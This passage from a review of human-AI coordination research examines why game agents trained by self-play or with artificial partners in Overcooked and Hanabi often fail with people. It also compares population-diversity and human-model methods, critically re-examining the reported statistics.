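The proxy's resemblance to the training clone may also have contributed. Both models used the same hand-chosen description of the kitchen, so they probably shared errors that people don't make. An agent that had adapted to those errors would keep part of its advantage with the proxy but not with people.

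After the human study, Carroll and colleagues improved the training settings and updated the simulated results, but they didn't repeat the study with people. The two sets of results therefore come from slightly different agents, and some of the difference between them may be due to the training settings rather than to the human partners.

### Guessing images

Two years earlier, *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) looked for a similar failure in conversation. In its game, an answering program sees a secret image, and its partner asks questions to pick that image out from a set of similar ones. One version of the answering program had only learned to imitate answers from conversations between people. The other had learned the same way and then practised with a questioning program, using reinforcement learning.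 In earlier work by Das and colleagues, this practice improved the average rank that the two programs gave the correct image from about 1,000 to about 500, in a set of some 10,000.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced the questioning program with people, who played 560 games. After nine questions, people needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the version trained by imitation and 7.19 with the version trained by self-play. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .44), and people rated the two versions about equally on accuracy, fluency and four other qualities. The researchers conclude that the improvement seen with an AI partner did not carry over to games with people.

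The study's comparison with AI questioners weakens this conclusion. On the same small sets of images, the answerer trained by self-play lowered the number of guesses only from 5.6 to 5.3 with one questioner. The other questioner needed 4.7 guesses whichever answerer it was paired with. Most of the gain came from improving the questioner, whose role people took over, so there was little improvement in the answerer that could have carried over to games with people.

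The study was also too small to detect an improvement this slight. If the games are treated as independent, combining the two reported margins of error puts the practised version's effect with people between about 0.4 fewer guesses and 1.1 more. That range includes a gain of 0.3 guesses, as large as the one with the AI questioner. The experiment shows that better scores between programs don't guarantee better help for people, but it is weak evidence that practising with a program made the answerer overfit to its partner.

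### Hanabi

*The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that teams of separately trained learning agents scored only slightly above zero out of 25 in Hanabi. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) collected published scores for many agents. One rule-based agent, built on principles of human conversation, averaged 12.6 with a copy of itself and 15.0 with people. The self-play agent that had averaged about 9 with Hu and colleagues' board game players scored 24.0 with a copy of itself. It therefore did better than the rule-based agent when paired with a copy but worse when paired with people, though Siu and colleagues warn that the test conditions varied.

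For comparison, pairs of people on one online platform score 17 on average, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). *The Hanabi Challenge* notes that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach, so such averages need careful interpretation.

Siu and colleagues ran an experiment with 29 people. Each person played three games with an Other-Play agent, trained to avoid private conventions, and three with SmartBot, the rule-based agent with the highest score in self-play. Participants didn't know which agent was which, and the order varied. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* describes SmartBot as using common human conventions. The researchers had expected the Other-Play agent to score higher and participants to prefer it.

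Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = .709). This doesn't establish that the agents were equally good, because results varied enormously. One participant scored 57 points more in three games with one agent than in three games with the other, out of a possible 75. Scores also rose from the first set of three games to the second. Each set had a different agent, so this improvement probably came from practice with the game or its interface. Learning one agent's habits would raise scores within a set, but the evidence for that kind of improvement was weaker (p = .061).

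People's preferences were much clearer. They favoured SmartBot on all seven questions, which asked which agent they preferred, trusted and understood, and which was more reliable and capable. Experienced players rated the Other-Play agent especially badly, while novices rated the two agents about equally. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on familiar patterns, which an unpredictable partner disrupts. They also report that experience was associated with higher scores only for SmartBot, but the correlations, 0.25 with SmartBot and 0.19 with Other-Play, are so similar that they are weak evidence of a difference between the agents.

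The study compared only one learned agent with one hand-written agent, so it can't show that learning itself was the problem. It also had no human partners for comparison. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), by contrast, 94 people each played Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one.

People did not always prefer the agent they scored better with. In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, three participants reached 24 of a possible 25 points in a game with the Other-Play agent. All three scored far more with it than with SmartBot over their three games, yet they chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. Another participant, whose hints the Other-Play agent had ignored, complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

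## Does training with many different partners solve the problem?

An agent that trains with one partner comes to depend on that partner's habits, so a natural remedy is to train it with many. Agents trained in the small population that Carroll and colleagues tested failed with people much as self-play agents did. Later methods build more varied populations, and the agents they train have worked clearly better with people in Overcooked. But some kinds of variety help far more than others, and in one 2026 comparison the population with the most varied behaviour produced the worst agent.

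### Why agents trained together grow alike

Suppose ten agents train in random pairs, and each pair has to pass in a corridor. They score a point if both keep left or both keep right. Six agents keep left and four keep right. A left-keeper matches five of its nine partners, while a right-keeper matches only three. If a right-keeper changes sides, it will match six. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes right-keepers to switch to the left, and each switch makes keeping right less rewarding for the remaining right-keepers. Eventually all ten agents keep left, so each agent's nine partners all follow the same convention.

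Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, point out that any game with a shared reward encourages agents in a population to play alike. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains the partners separately.

### Fictitious Co-Play

First, Strouse and colleagues trained 32 agents by self-play. The agents shared a design and differed only in the random numbers that set their starting state. They never trained together, so nothing pushed them towards a common convention. The researchers saved three copies, or checkpoints, of each agent: one before training, one when it reached half of its final reward, and one at the end. This gave them 96 partners, ranging in skill from beginner to expert, without any extra training.

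They then froze all 96 and trained a new agent with them, drawing partners at random. The new agent is the best response to the whole pool, so it maximises its average return:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi, \pi_k)$$

Here $K$ is the number of partners and $\pi_k$ is the policy of partner $k$. A frozen partner still reacts to what happens in the kitchen, but it no longer learns, so the new agent has to adapt to it.

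Training with many partners is not enough if the agent cannot tell them apart. In a single round of the lever game, a new agent can match only about one in nine self-play partners, however many it has trained with. Over ten rounds with a partner that keeps the same lever, the agent can copy the partner's first choice and score about 9.1 points. The agents in this study had a memory, which makes this adjustment possible. But training only with partners that keep the same lever does not prepare an agent for a partner that also copies. When both copy, they swap levers every round and never match.

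Strouse and colleagues first tested their agents with simulated partners. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per 540-step game across five kitchens. In the last two columns, the training partners' neural networks also differed in size and in whether they had memory.

| Test partner | All checkpoints | Final checkpoints only | All checkpoints, varied networks | Final checkpoints only, varied networks |
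|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without the earlier checkpoints, deliveries with the human proxy fell from 10.6 to 4.7. Varying the networks recovered part of this loss, but it added nothing when the earlier checkpoints were included. With untrained partners, which act more or less at random, deliveries fell from 8.6 to 1.0. The full method had an advantage in that test because its agent had trained with other untrained partners. The result with the proxy is more impressive, because none of the 96 training partners had learned from people. A plausible explanation is that expert partners always do their share, so an agent trained only with experts never learns what to do when its partner is slow or does nothing.

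The study with people had similar results. Each of 114 people recruited online played 20 one-minute games with different agents and kitchens, and said after every two games which partner they preferred. Averaged over the kitchens, they delivered more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with agents trained by self-play, by population play or with a model cloned from human play (p < .001 for each comparison), and they preferred it to all three. Leaving the earlier checkpoints out of training lowered the score with people too (p < .001).

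This doesn't show that human data is unnecessary. Strouse and colleagues recorded about 6,000 steps of human play per kitchen, a third of what Carroll and colleagues had, and used half of that for the proxy. They also compared training with one cloned partner to training with 96 artificial ones. They suggest that combining variety with human-like play might produce a stronger agent than either alone.

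The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved in 35 per cent of steps, more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. A blocked cook stands still, so more movement may mean fewer collisions, although the researchers didn't count collisions directly. People moved rarely, which an agent encounters in training if its partners include beginners, but not if they are all experts.

In kitchens with two pots, Strouse and colleagues measured the difference between each pot's share of a player's use, where 0 means equal use and 1 means the player used only one pot. The difference was 0.11 for the Fictitious Co-Play agent and 0.14 for people. All the other agents strongly favoured one pot, a habit Carroll and colleagues had also noticed in self-play agents.

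### Rewarding partners for acting differently

Training agents separately leaves the variety of their conventions to chance. *POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) trained self-play agents for a game in which two players must meet at one of four landmarks. Groups of four agents covered 2.8 landmarks on average, and in one of the five groups all four agents settled on the same landmark. Four independent random choices would cover 2.7 on average, so the average is close to chance, although *POPGEN* describes the result as a collapse. If 32 agents chose independently at random, the chance of missing a particular landmark would be about 1 in 10,000. More training runs are therefore enough if self-play finds every convention fairly often, but they help little with behaviour that self-play hardly ever produces, such as a skilled cook who refuses to carry plates.

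Researchers have therefore looked for ways to create variety among training partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) lists several, including giving each partner a random extra reward and sampling partners from a generative model.

Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, reward partners for taking actions that are rare in the population as a whole. They trained five partners, each playing with a copy of itself, and replaced the ordinary reward $r_t$ with

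$$r_t - \alpha \log \bar\pi(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad \bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a \mid s)$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the average of the $n$ partners' policies, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Actions that are less likely under the average policy get a larger bonus. This favours a population with high entropy, meaning the next action of a randomly chosen partner is hard to predict.

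The entropy bonus can be the same for partners that differ from one another and partners that each act randomly. If one of two partners always goes left and the other always goes right, their average policy is half left and half right, just as it would be if both tossed a coin. The new agent can learn something about its partner by watching it only in the first case. Zhao and colleagues wanted both kinds of variety, and in their recordings one of the resulting cooks throws an onion onto a random spot.

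Zhao and colleagues also trained the final agent more often with difficult partners, because an agent that maximises its average score can neglect the partners it does badly with. In the simplest version of their rule, with five partners, the hardest appears in a third of the games and the easiest in one fifteenth.

The resulting agent scored higher with a human proxy than Fictitious Co-Play did in all five kitchens. However, this version of Fictitious Co-Play used ten self-play agents instead of the original 32, and it had already improved when Zhao and colleagues increased the number from five to ten. Their result shows that rewarding variety can work with fewer partners, but not that it beats Fictitious Co-Play with 32.

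Zhao and colleagues also tested the agent with online workers. It had the highest average score across the kitchens, about level with pairs of people. They tested Fictitious Co-Play themselves but took the scores for self-play and population-based training from Carroll and colleagues' earlier study, so differences between the two groups of participants could have affected the comparisons with those two methods.

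### Looking for partners that don't fit together

Two partners can act differently without needing different help. For example, two cooks might take separate routes to the same pot and both work well with the same person. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore measure how much conventions differ through cross-play, which pairs players from separately trained teams. If these players score badly together, their conventions are incompatible. The method, CoMeDi, adds one convention at a time. Each new convention should score well when both players follow it and badly when paired with the most compatible earlier convention.

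On its own, this goal encourages sabotage. Suppose a cook starts every game by putting a plate in an odd place. A copy of the cook picks the plate up, but other partners leave it there. The cook can then work normally with partners that pick up the plate and do nothing with the rest. Its cross-play score is low even if it would otherwise cook just as the others do. Sarkar and colleagues call a signal like the plate a handshake.

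Their safeguard is called mixed play. The game starts with a random mixture of moves from the new convention's games with itself and its games with the earlier one. At a random moment it switches, without warning, to the new convention playing with itself, and only the reward after the switch counts. An untouched plate no longer tells the cook that a low score is wanted, so sabotage becomes costly. The new convention $\pi_n$ maximises

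$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n) - \alpha J(\pi_n,\pi^*) + \beta J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the earlier convention that suits it best and $J_M$ is the return from mixed play. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ control how strongly the method seeks incompatibility and discourages sabotage.

Sarkar and colleagues tested mixed play in a small game where two players move along a line of five places and score well when they land on the same one. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. When the new convention was trained without mixed play, a player stepped off in 16 per cent of its games with the earlier convention. With $\beta = 0.5$, no player stepped off, and the new convention reached the perfect score of 2 when paired with itself. With $\beta = 1$, the new convention played exactly like the earlier one in 24 per cent of games, so weighting mixed play too heavily removes some of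 the variety.

The final agent learns by self-play while also imitating every convention in the collection. In Coordination Ring, 25 people averaged 3.68 with the CoMeDi agent, 2.48 with a version trained without mixed play, 2.24 with an agent whose training partners only had to choose different actions, and 2.08 with a self-play agent (p < .001 for each comparison with CoMeDi). They averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, slightly lower than with CoMeDi (p = .045).

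Sarkar and colleagues trained a classifier to match situations from these games to eight conventions. It could assign about half of the situations with some confidence. By this measure, 20 of the 25 people mostly followed the first convention, three the eighth and two the third. Plain self-play had found the first convention, yet the self-play agent had the lowest score.

So most people may have needed a partner that could cope when they departed from the usual convention, as all of them did at times, rather than a partner with a different convention. The evidence is limited, though, because the situations came from games with the CoMeDi agent, which may have drawn people towards the usual convention.

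### Blocked states and partners written as code

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* creates variety by reducing a training partner's reward when it comes close to a chosen state, for example when it takes a certain path through the kitchen. The partner then has to find another way to do the job. The assistant gets no information about which state is blocked and trains for the ordinary reward. On average, it plays half its games with these partners and half with copies of itself.

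The method learns to avoid blocking states that the partners need, because a cook who avoids the place where plates are kept is little help. In Counter Circuit, the cross-play score fell from 168 to 119 without this precaution. It fell to 69 when training left out the copies, and to 38 when training left out the blocked partners.

State blocking made its largest gain in a game where four agents must reach four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Agents from separate runs of state blocking averaged 957 points together, compared with 236 for Fictitious Co-Play and 77 for self-play, although every method scored above 940 when agents played with copies of themselves. A method can also do well in cross-play if all its runs end up alike, but state blocking also had the best results with partners trained by other methods, which makes that explanation less likely.

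Forty people then played Overcooked with the agents without knowing which method had produced each one. They scored highest with the state-blocking agent in all five kitchens. On average across the kitchens, they also collided least per delivery with it and rated it the smoothest to work with. This is good evidence that the benefit extends to people. The size of the lead is less certain, because the researchers tuned their own method for each environment but followed official implementations for the others.

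Another way to avoid trivial differences is to describe the partners in words. In PopGen, a language model describes several kinds of partner and then writes a program for each. For example, one cook might only carry onions to the pot. Other models check whether each program behaves as described and suggest corrections. A new agent then trains with the finished partners.

Teiletche and colleagues tested their new agent, PopGen, only with simulated partners whose behaviour they had scripted. PopGen had the highest average reward in all four games. In Overcooked, it averaged 121 points to CoMeDi's 86, but the results varied widely between runs. CoMeDi did better with two of the four test partners, and PopGen's lead came mainly from one partner, with which it scored 341 to CoMeDi's 81. PopGen averaged 31 points with its worst partner, CoMeDi averaged 11 with its worst, and Fictitious Co-Play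 averaged 0.

The comparison with Fictitious Co-Play is not very informative, because its population came from self-play pairs that spent most of their time carrying onions and delivered almost no soup. Each test partner also did only part of the work, which makes the test partners more like PopGen's training partners than like most people. In this test, adding new kinds of training partner raised the average score until there were about four kinds, after which it levelled off. With only one or two kinds, the agent failed completely with at least one test partner.

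### New kitchens as well as new partners

An agent can meet many partners and still learn habits that work only in the kitchen where it trained. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) vary both partners and kitchens, using a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). They train partners by self-play in many randomly generated kitchens and save early, middle and late checkpoints. A new agent then trains with these frozen checkpoints as partners, again in many kitchens. It also learns to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on its partner's next action.

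Zhang and colleagues first tested this in a simple game where two players must stand on the same one of two goals. All the methods did well with familiar partners and goal positions. When the goals moved, self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed. Agents trained by self-play in many environments still did well with the new positions, but when their partners were also new, they scored only about half as much as CECP agents. Even agents trained in many environments could therefore form private conventions.

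In the Overcooked study, 73 people each played one game with each of six agents in one of two kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. They scored highest with the CECP agent, rated it the most adaptable, and found it less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. CECP had not been trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five agents, including Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi, had.

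The fifth rival was also trained in many kitchens, by self-play, so the variety of kitchens alone doesn't explain CECP's lead. The varied partners, the prediction task or both must have contributed. Each CECP agent took 3 billion training steps, a hundred times as many as state blocking used.

### Which differences matter?

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the partners in each population differed in their choice of actions, on a scale where 0 means that they all act alike. Their own population was the least varied on average, at 0.30, compared with 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play, 0.34 for the maximum-entropy population and 0.43 for CoMeDi. Yet it produced the agent that did best with people. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the CECP agent also had the advantage of many kitchens and the prediction task. But it shows that good coordination doesn't require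 a high value on this measure.

Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) studied the question more directly in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume. They searched for teams that differed in how often they picked up onions, picked up plates and filled pots. They sorted the teams into 1,000 cells by these counts and kept the best one found for each cell. They then trained one agent with this population and other agents with four existing populations, and tested all the agents with unfamiliar simulated partners in six kitchens.

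| Training population | Variety of skill | Variety of behaviour | Loss when the partner changes | Score with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 16.36 | 7.46 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| Maximum entropy | 16.97 | 6.65 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| Different courses of play | 16.24 | 7.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| Hidden preferences | 14.32 | 8.61 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
| Systematic search | 4.77 | 10.34 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

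The systematic search produced the most varied behaviour and the lowest score. Across all five populations, the rank correlation between variety of behaviour and score was −0.4. Without the systematic search it was 0.2, so the negative correlation does not mean that variety is harmful.

The last population also varied by far the least in skill. The other methods included partners from different stages of training, while the systematic search kept the best team for each kind of behaviour. The population's low score may have the same cause as the drop Strouse and colleagues found when they left out the beginners. All its teams also started from the same trained agent, and the search changed only the last layer of their networks, so they may have shared habits that the counts did not capture.

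Hedayatian and colleagues propose that a good population teaches the agent to recognise its partner. To test this, they replaced the partner halfway through a game and calculated the loss:

$$\Delta_{ij} = J_{ii} - J_{ij}$$

$J_{ii}$ is the return when the agent plays the whole game with partner $i$, and $J_{ij}$ is the return when partner $j$ takes over halfway. An agent that has adjusted to the first partner should do worse after the change, while one that treats all partners alike should lose little on average.

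The average loss had a rank correlation of 0.7 with the score, which fits the proposal. But with only five populations, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance about 23 per cent of the time. The loss can also arise because the second partner takes over a kitchen that someone else has arranged and may not know what to do with it. The hidden-preferences population came first on both measures, but the researchers tested all the agents with partners built in much the same way as that population.

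Zhang and colleagues have more direct evidence that an agent can learn to recognize what kind of partner it has. They used the CECP agent's internal activity to predict whether its partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training. Their accuracy was above chance and improved as the game went on. The same method did not work on the agent trained by self-play in many kitchens.

The CECP agent also acted on this information. In one Coordination Ring situation, the upper pot needed one more onion and the nearer pot needed two. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually put its onion in the nearer pot, as if it expected the partner to add the last one. With a less trained partner, it tended to fill the upper pot, which would start at least one soup cooking. When it played with people, its internal estimate of their skill loosely matched how much experience they reported.

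Variety of skill has the strongest support of the kinds tested so far, because leaving out the less skilled partners lowered scores both in simulation and with people. The CoMeDi study suggests that varying partners' conventions also helps, if the conventions require different responses from the agent. Learning to read the partner could explain both results, since the agent has to notice and adjust to a partner who is slow or follows another convention. But the evidence that this ability itself improves coordination still comes from simulation. Zhang and colleagues found that removing the prediction task lowered cross-play scores, but they did not repeat the comparison with people.

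A larger population does not fully solve the problem either. If partners can follow either of two conventions at each of ten independent points in a task, there are 1,024 possible combinations. An agent that can recognise each choice separately may need to train on only a few of these, while one that has to learn each combination as a whole would need to train on them all. Strouse and colleagues warn that more complex games may require unrealistically large populations. They add that if people approach a task in a way that its reward function does not reflect, any method that uses no human data may produce a poor partner.

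## Do models learned from human behaviour solve it?

Recordings of people contain habits that a population of artificial partners may never produce. Training an agent with a human model learned from such recordings can help, as Carroll and colleagues showed with a cloned human, but the agent can overfit to the model's own faults. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on whether human data helps when the artificial partners are already varied. In a test with 80 people, adding recorded human play to a varied set of partners raised the average score by 12 per cent in one kitchen and 5 per cent in another, though the smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

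### Where a clone is weakest

Behaviour cloning needs examples of each kind of situation, and a few games contain hardly any examples of rare ones. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, trained a clone on 20 Overcooked games, each from a different kitchen. The cooks in these games, like real people, spent about 55 per cent of their steps waiting. The clone matched the recordings fairly well by giving waiting too high a probability, but when two copies cooked together in five new kitchens, they never delivered a soup.

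Errors also compound, because one odd action can leave a cloned cook in a situation the recordings don't cover, where it is more likely to make another mistake. People would recover, but they rarely make such errors, so the recordings contain few examples of recovery.

During training, the agent also puts the clone in unfamiliar situations, for example by giving a hint in Hanabi that no person would give. The clone's responses in these situations are arbitrary, and the agent can come to depend on them.

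More data reduces these problems without removing them. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained a clone of human players on 235,000 online games of Hanabi. The clone predicted 64 per cent of people's moves, and two copies averaged 19.72 points together. An agent trained with the clone averaged 23.19 with it, which the researchers consider suspiciously high for such a weak partner. The agent averaged 16.73 with 56 people of mixed skill. The people may account for much of that drop, since human experts averaged only 14.54 with the same group. Training with a clone made from this much data can therefore produce a useful partner, even if the training score is misleading.

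Recordings of two people also can't show how a person reacts to an artificial partner, and a clone doesn't improve with practice as people can. In the study by Liang and colleagues, about half the participants called themselves novices at Overcooked, and scores rose as people played more rounds.

### Recording people with the agent

The obvious fix is to have people play with the current agent, add these games to the recordings, and then retrain the human model and the agent. The new recordings cover the situations that this agent creates, including people's reactions to it. But the retrained agent will behave differently and create other situations, so developers may have to repeat the process several times.

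A related method, DAgger, takes little effort when the teacher is a program. *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks* (He, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) used it to train a simulated robot to imitate an expert program, which chose an action in every situation the robot reached.

Developers have to recruit and pay people for every round. Hu, Wu and colleagues gave each tester a gift card worth 40 or 80 dollars for a session of up to an hour, and still couldn't collect enough games to distinguish between their two main agents. Early rounds are also partly wasted, because they record people's reactions to habits the finished agent may not have. Computing time is a smaller obstacle, since Liang and colleagues could train an agent in about a day.

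These costs rule out training with human partners for millions of steps, but not occasionally collecting a new batch of games with them. Yet Yang and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, and Hu, Wu and colleagues all built their human models from games in which the agent did not play.

### Starting from a competent cook

A neural network normally starts with random weights, so a model trained to imitate human cooks has to learn even the basics from recorded games, such as putting soup on a plate. Yang and colleagues instead trained an agent by self-play in kitchens drawn at random from about ten trillion layouts, copied its weights into the human model, and then continued training on the recorded games. The model then only had to learn from the recordings how people differ from an efficient cook. The method assumes that people behave more like an efficient cook than a random one.

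The new human model delivered soups in the unfamiliar kitchens, and its score was much closer to that of the recorded cooks. But it predicted the recorded actions about as well as the clone that never delivered anything, so prediction error alone did not distinguish a working human model from one that failed at the task.

Yang and colleagues then trained assistants with the different human models. Those trained with the improved models scored highest in almost every test kitchen, though sometimes only by a little. Training with a bad enough human model can be worse than using no human data, as the assistant trained with the ordinary clone did worse than a self-play agent. Carroll and colleagues had found the opposite, but their clone received 66 hand-chosen facts about a single kitchen, while the new one had to work out what mattered from 910 numbers and across many kitchens.

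The only test partner was a simulated human, with some settings fitted to real play, which also produced the recordings. The study had no agent trained with a varied population either, so its results don't show whether human data improves on variety. The method may also bring back an old problem, because in situations the recordings don't cover, the human model probably relies on what it learned in self-play, including private conventions that an assistant could come to depend on.

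### A model with many playing styles

A single clone blends the people it imitates. If half of them walk clockwise round a ring and half anticlockwise, a clone without memory may change direction halfway. GAMMA, the method of Liang and colleagues, gives the human model an extra input $z$, a list of 16 numbers that stands for a playing style. Nobody labels the styles. One network, the encoder, reads a recorded game and proposes likely values of $z$. Another, the decoder, uses $z$ and the game so far to predict the player's next action. Training maximises

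$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\Big[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t})\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the recorded game, $\tau_{<t}$ is the part before action $a_t$, $q$ is the encoder's distribution over styles, and $p$ is the probability the decoder gives to the action the player took. The sum rewards good predictions. The KL term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the styles close to a standard normal distribution, so a random draw from that distribution usually gives a usable style.

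For each training game, the method draws a new $z$ and uses the decoder as the agent's partner. A value between two recorded styles gives a partner that is in neither recording. The model can learn from simulated partners, people or both. To combine them, Liang and colleagues trained the model first on 100,000 simulated games and then on a small set of human ones. They also drew $z$ from near the average for the human games, so that the agent trained mostly with human-like partners.

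Each of the 80 participants played one-minute games with nine agents in random order. The kitchens were Counter Circuit and a new one, Multi-strategy Counter. The new kitchen offers both onion and tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. In the table, "direct" means the agent trained with the original partners or, for human recordings, with an ordinary clone.

| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Multi-strategy, direct | Multi-strategy, GAMMA |
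|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| Maximum entropy | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human recordings | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| Maximum entropy and human recordings | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

The agent trained with an ordinary clone beat all three directly trained rivals in the new kitchen, but two of them beat it in Counter Circuit. So neither human data nor variety was always better. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Fictitious Co-Play, which had 24 partners here instead of the 96 that Strouse and colleagues used.

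Adding human recordings to the varied maximum-entropy population raised the GAMMA agent's score from 81.1 to 91.1 in Counter Circuit and from 88.3 to 93.1 in the new kitchen. Liang and colleagues do not test these differences. If the games are treated as independent, the published margins of error put the first gain at about 2.8 standard errors and the second at only 1.2. The settings also list 150 million training steps for human data and 100 million for simulated data, so longer training may account for part of the gain. In the new kitchen, the lead of the agent trained on both over the one trained with an ordinary clone was not significant either (p = .43).

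A flexible human model can itself overfit when it is trained on few recordings. In an earlier round of tests with people, Liang and colleagues compared retraining the whole model on human games with retraining only the decoder. Retraining the whole model gave a higher score in Counter Circuit (91.8 against 82.8) but a much lower one in the new kitchen (34.1 against 103.8). The researchers attribute this to the small number of human games, and a stronger KL penalty later removed most of the problem.

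A generative model also depends on the simulated games it is trained on. The CoMeDi population never learned to use tomatoes, because mixing onion and tomato strategies could ruin a dish. The generative model trained on its games never used tomatoes either, and the resulting agents did badly with people.

### Planning that stays close to human play

An agent can also avoid situations its human model handles badly by playing as people do unless something else is clearly better. This is the idea of piKL, which Jacob and colleagues introduced and Hu, Wu and colleagues applied to Hanabi. It chooses action $a$ with a probability proportional to

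$$\pi_{\text{human}}(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{human}}(a)$ is the probability the clone assigns to action $a$, and $Q(a)$ is the score the agent can expect after taking it. A search estimates $Q(a)$ by playing out many possible continuations. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the agent closer to human play and puts less weight on the score.

Suppose people give a certain hint 90 per cent of the time and make a certain odd discard 0.1 per cent of the time. The agent is equally likely to choose either action when the discard's expected score is higher by $\lambda \log 900$. That is 6.8 points with $\lambda = 1$, a large gap in a game with a maximum score of 25, and 0.68 points with $\lambda = 0.1$. A move that people would find baffling can therefore still be justified by a large gain, but not by a small and possibly illusory one.

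Hu, Wu and colleagues used this rule at three stages. First, they improved the human model by using search to generate 250,000 new games with several values of $\lambda$ and training a network to imitate them. The resulting partners ranged from ordinary players to very strong ones that still played much like people. Second, when they trained the agent with these partners, they added $\lambda \log \pi_{\text{human}}(a)$ to the value of each action, which penalised moves that people rarely choose. Third, during play, a search checked the agent's choices for serious mistakes but otherwise stayed close to them.

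In tests with people, the complete method did not score significantly higher than the agent trained with an ordinary clone. The study did not include an agent trained with varied partners, so it does not show whether training with human data works better than training with varied partners. The approach also needs many recordings. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* calls for methods that make better use of limited human data.

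### Updating the picture of the partner

Even a good human model describes people in general, while an assistant has to work with one person. He et al. studied a simulated robot arm that scratches an itch for someone with limited movement. The robot has to infer the itch's location from the person's movements, and people differ in where they itch and how much effort they make.

Their method, PALM, learns to compress the last four steps of interaction into a few numbers that predict the person's next movement. The robot also uses these numbers to choose its own action. With a new person, it can keep improving its predictions without a reward signal, because it sees how the person moves. This is a small version of collecting new data with the current agent, except that the data come from the person the robot is helping.

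He and colleagues divided the arms into four areas, trained the robot with itches in three of them, and tested it with itches in the fourth. In the simplest version, PALM scored 0.75 with familiar people and 0.48 with unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 1 is the reward of an ideal helper. A network that also had a memory but didn't learn to predict movements scored about the same with familiar people, at 0.79, and much lower with unfamiliar ones, at 0.25. In the hardest version, where people also differed in effort, PALM's score fell less, from 0.34 to 0.25, but it didn't help either group much.

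These people were simulated in both training and testing, and they had learned their movements together with a robot. Real patients may move in ways that a simulated person and robot would not discover together. The experiment supports learning about the partner during the task, but it used no human data, so it can't show whether such data would help. He et al. also warn that the robot has no safe behaviour to fall back on if the person acts very differently from those in training.

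In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a generative model on games between simulated partners and sorted their playing styles into clusters. They then trained an agent, TALENTS, with partners generated from each cluster, telling it which cluster the partner came from. With a new partner, TALENTS has to work out the cluster itself.

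Each cluster $c$ has a weight $w_c$, and all $K$ clusters start with equal weights. After every action, the agent updates them:

$$\tilde w_c = \frac{w_c\, p_c^{\eta}}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j^{\eta}}, \qquad w_c^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability that cluster $c$ assigned to what the partner did, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The last term gives every cluster a small share of the weight, however badly it has predicted so far. The agent then plays the response it learned for the cluster with the largest weight.

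This shared weight helps the agent adapt faster when its partner changes style. Suppose there are two clusters, $\eta = 1$, and the right cluster always gives the partner's action twice the probability that the wrong one does. Without the shared weight, the odds after 100 actions are $2^{100}$ to 1, and if the partner then switches to the other style, the agent needs another 100 actions to get back to even odds. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the odds can never exceed 199 to 1, so eight actions are enough.

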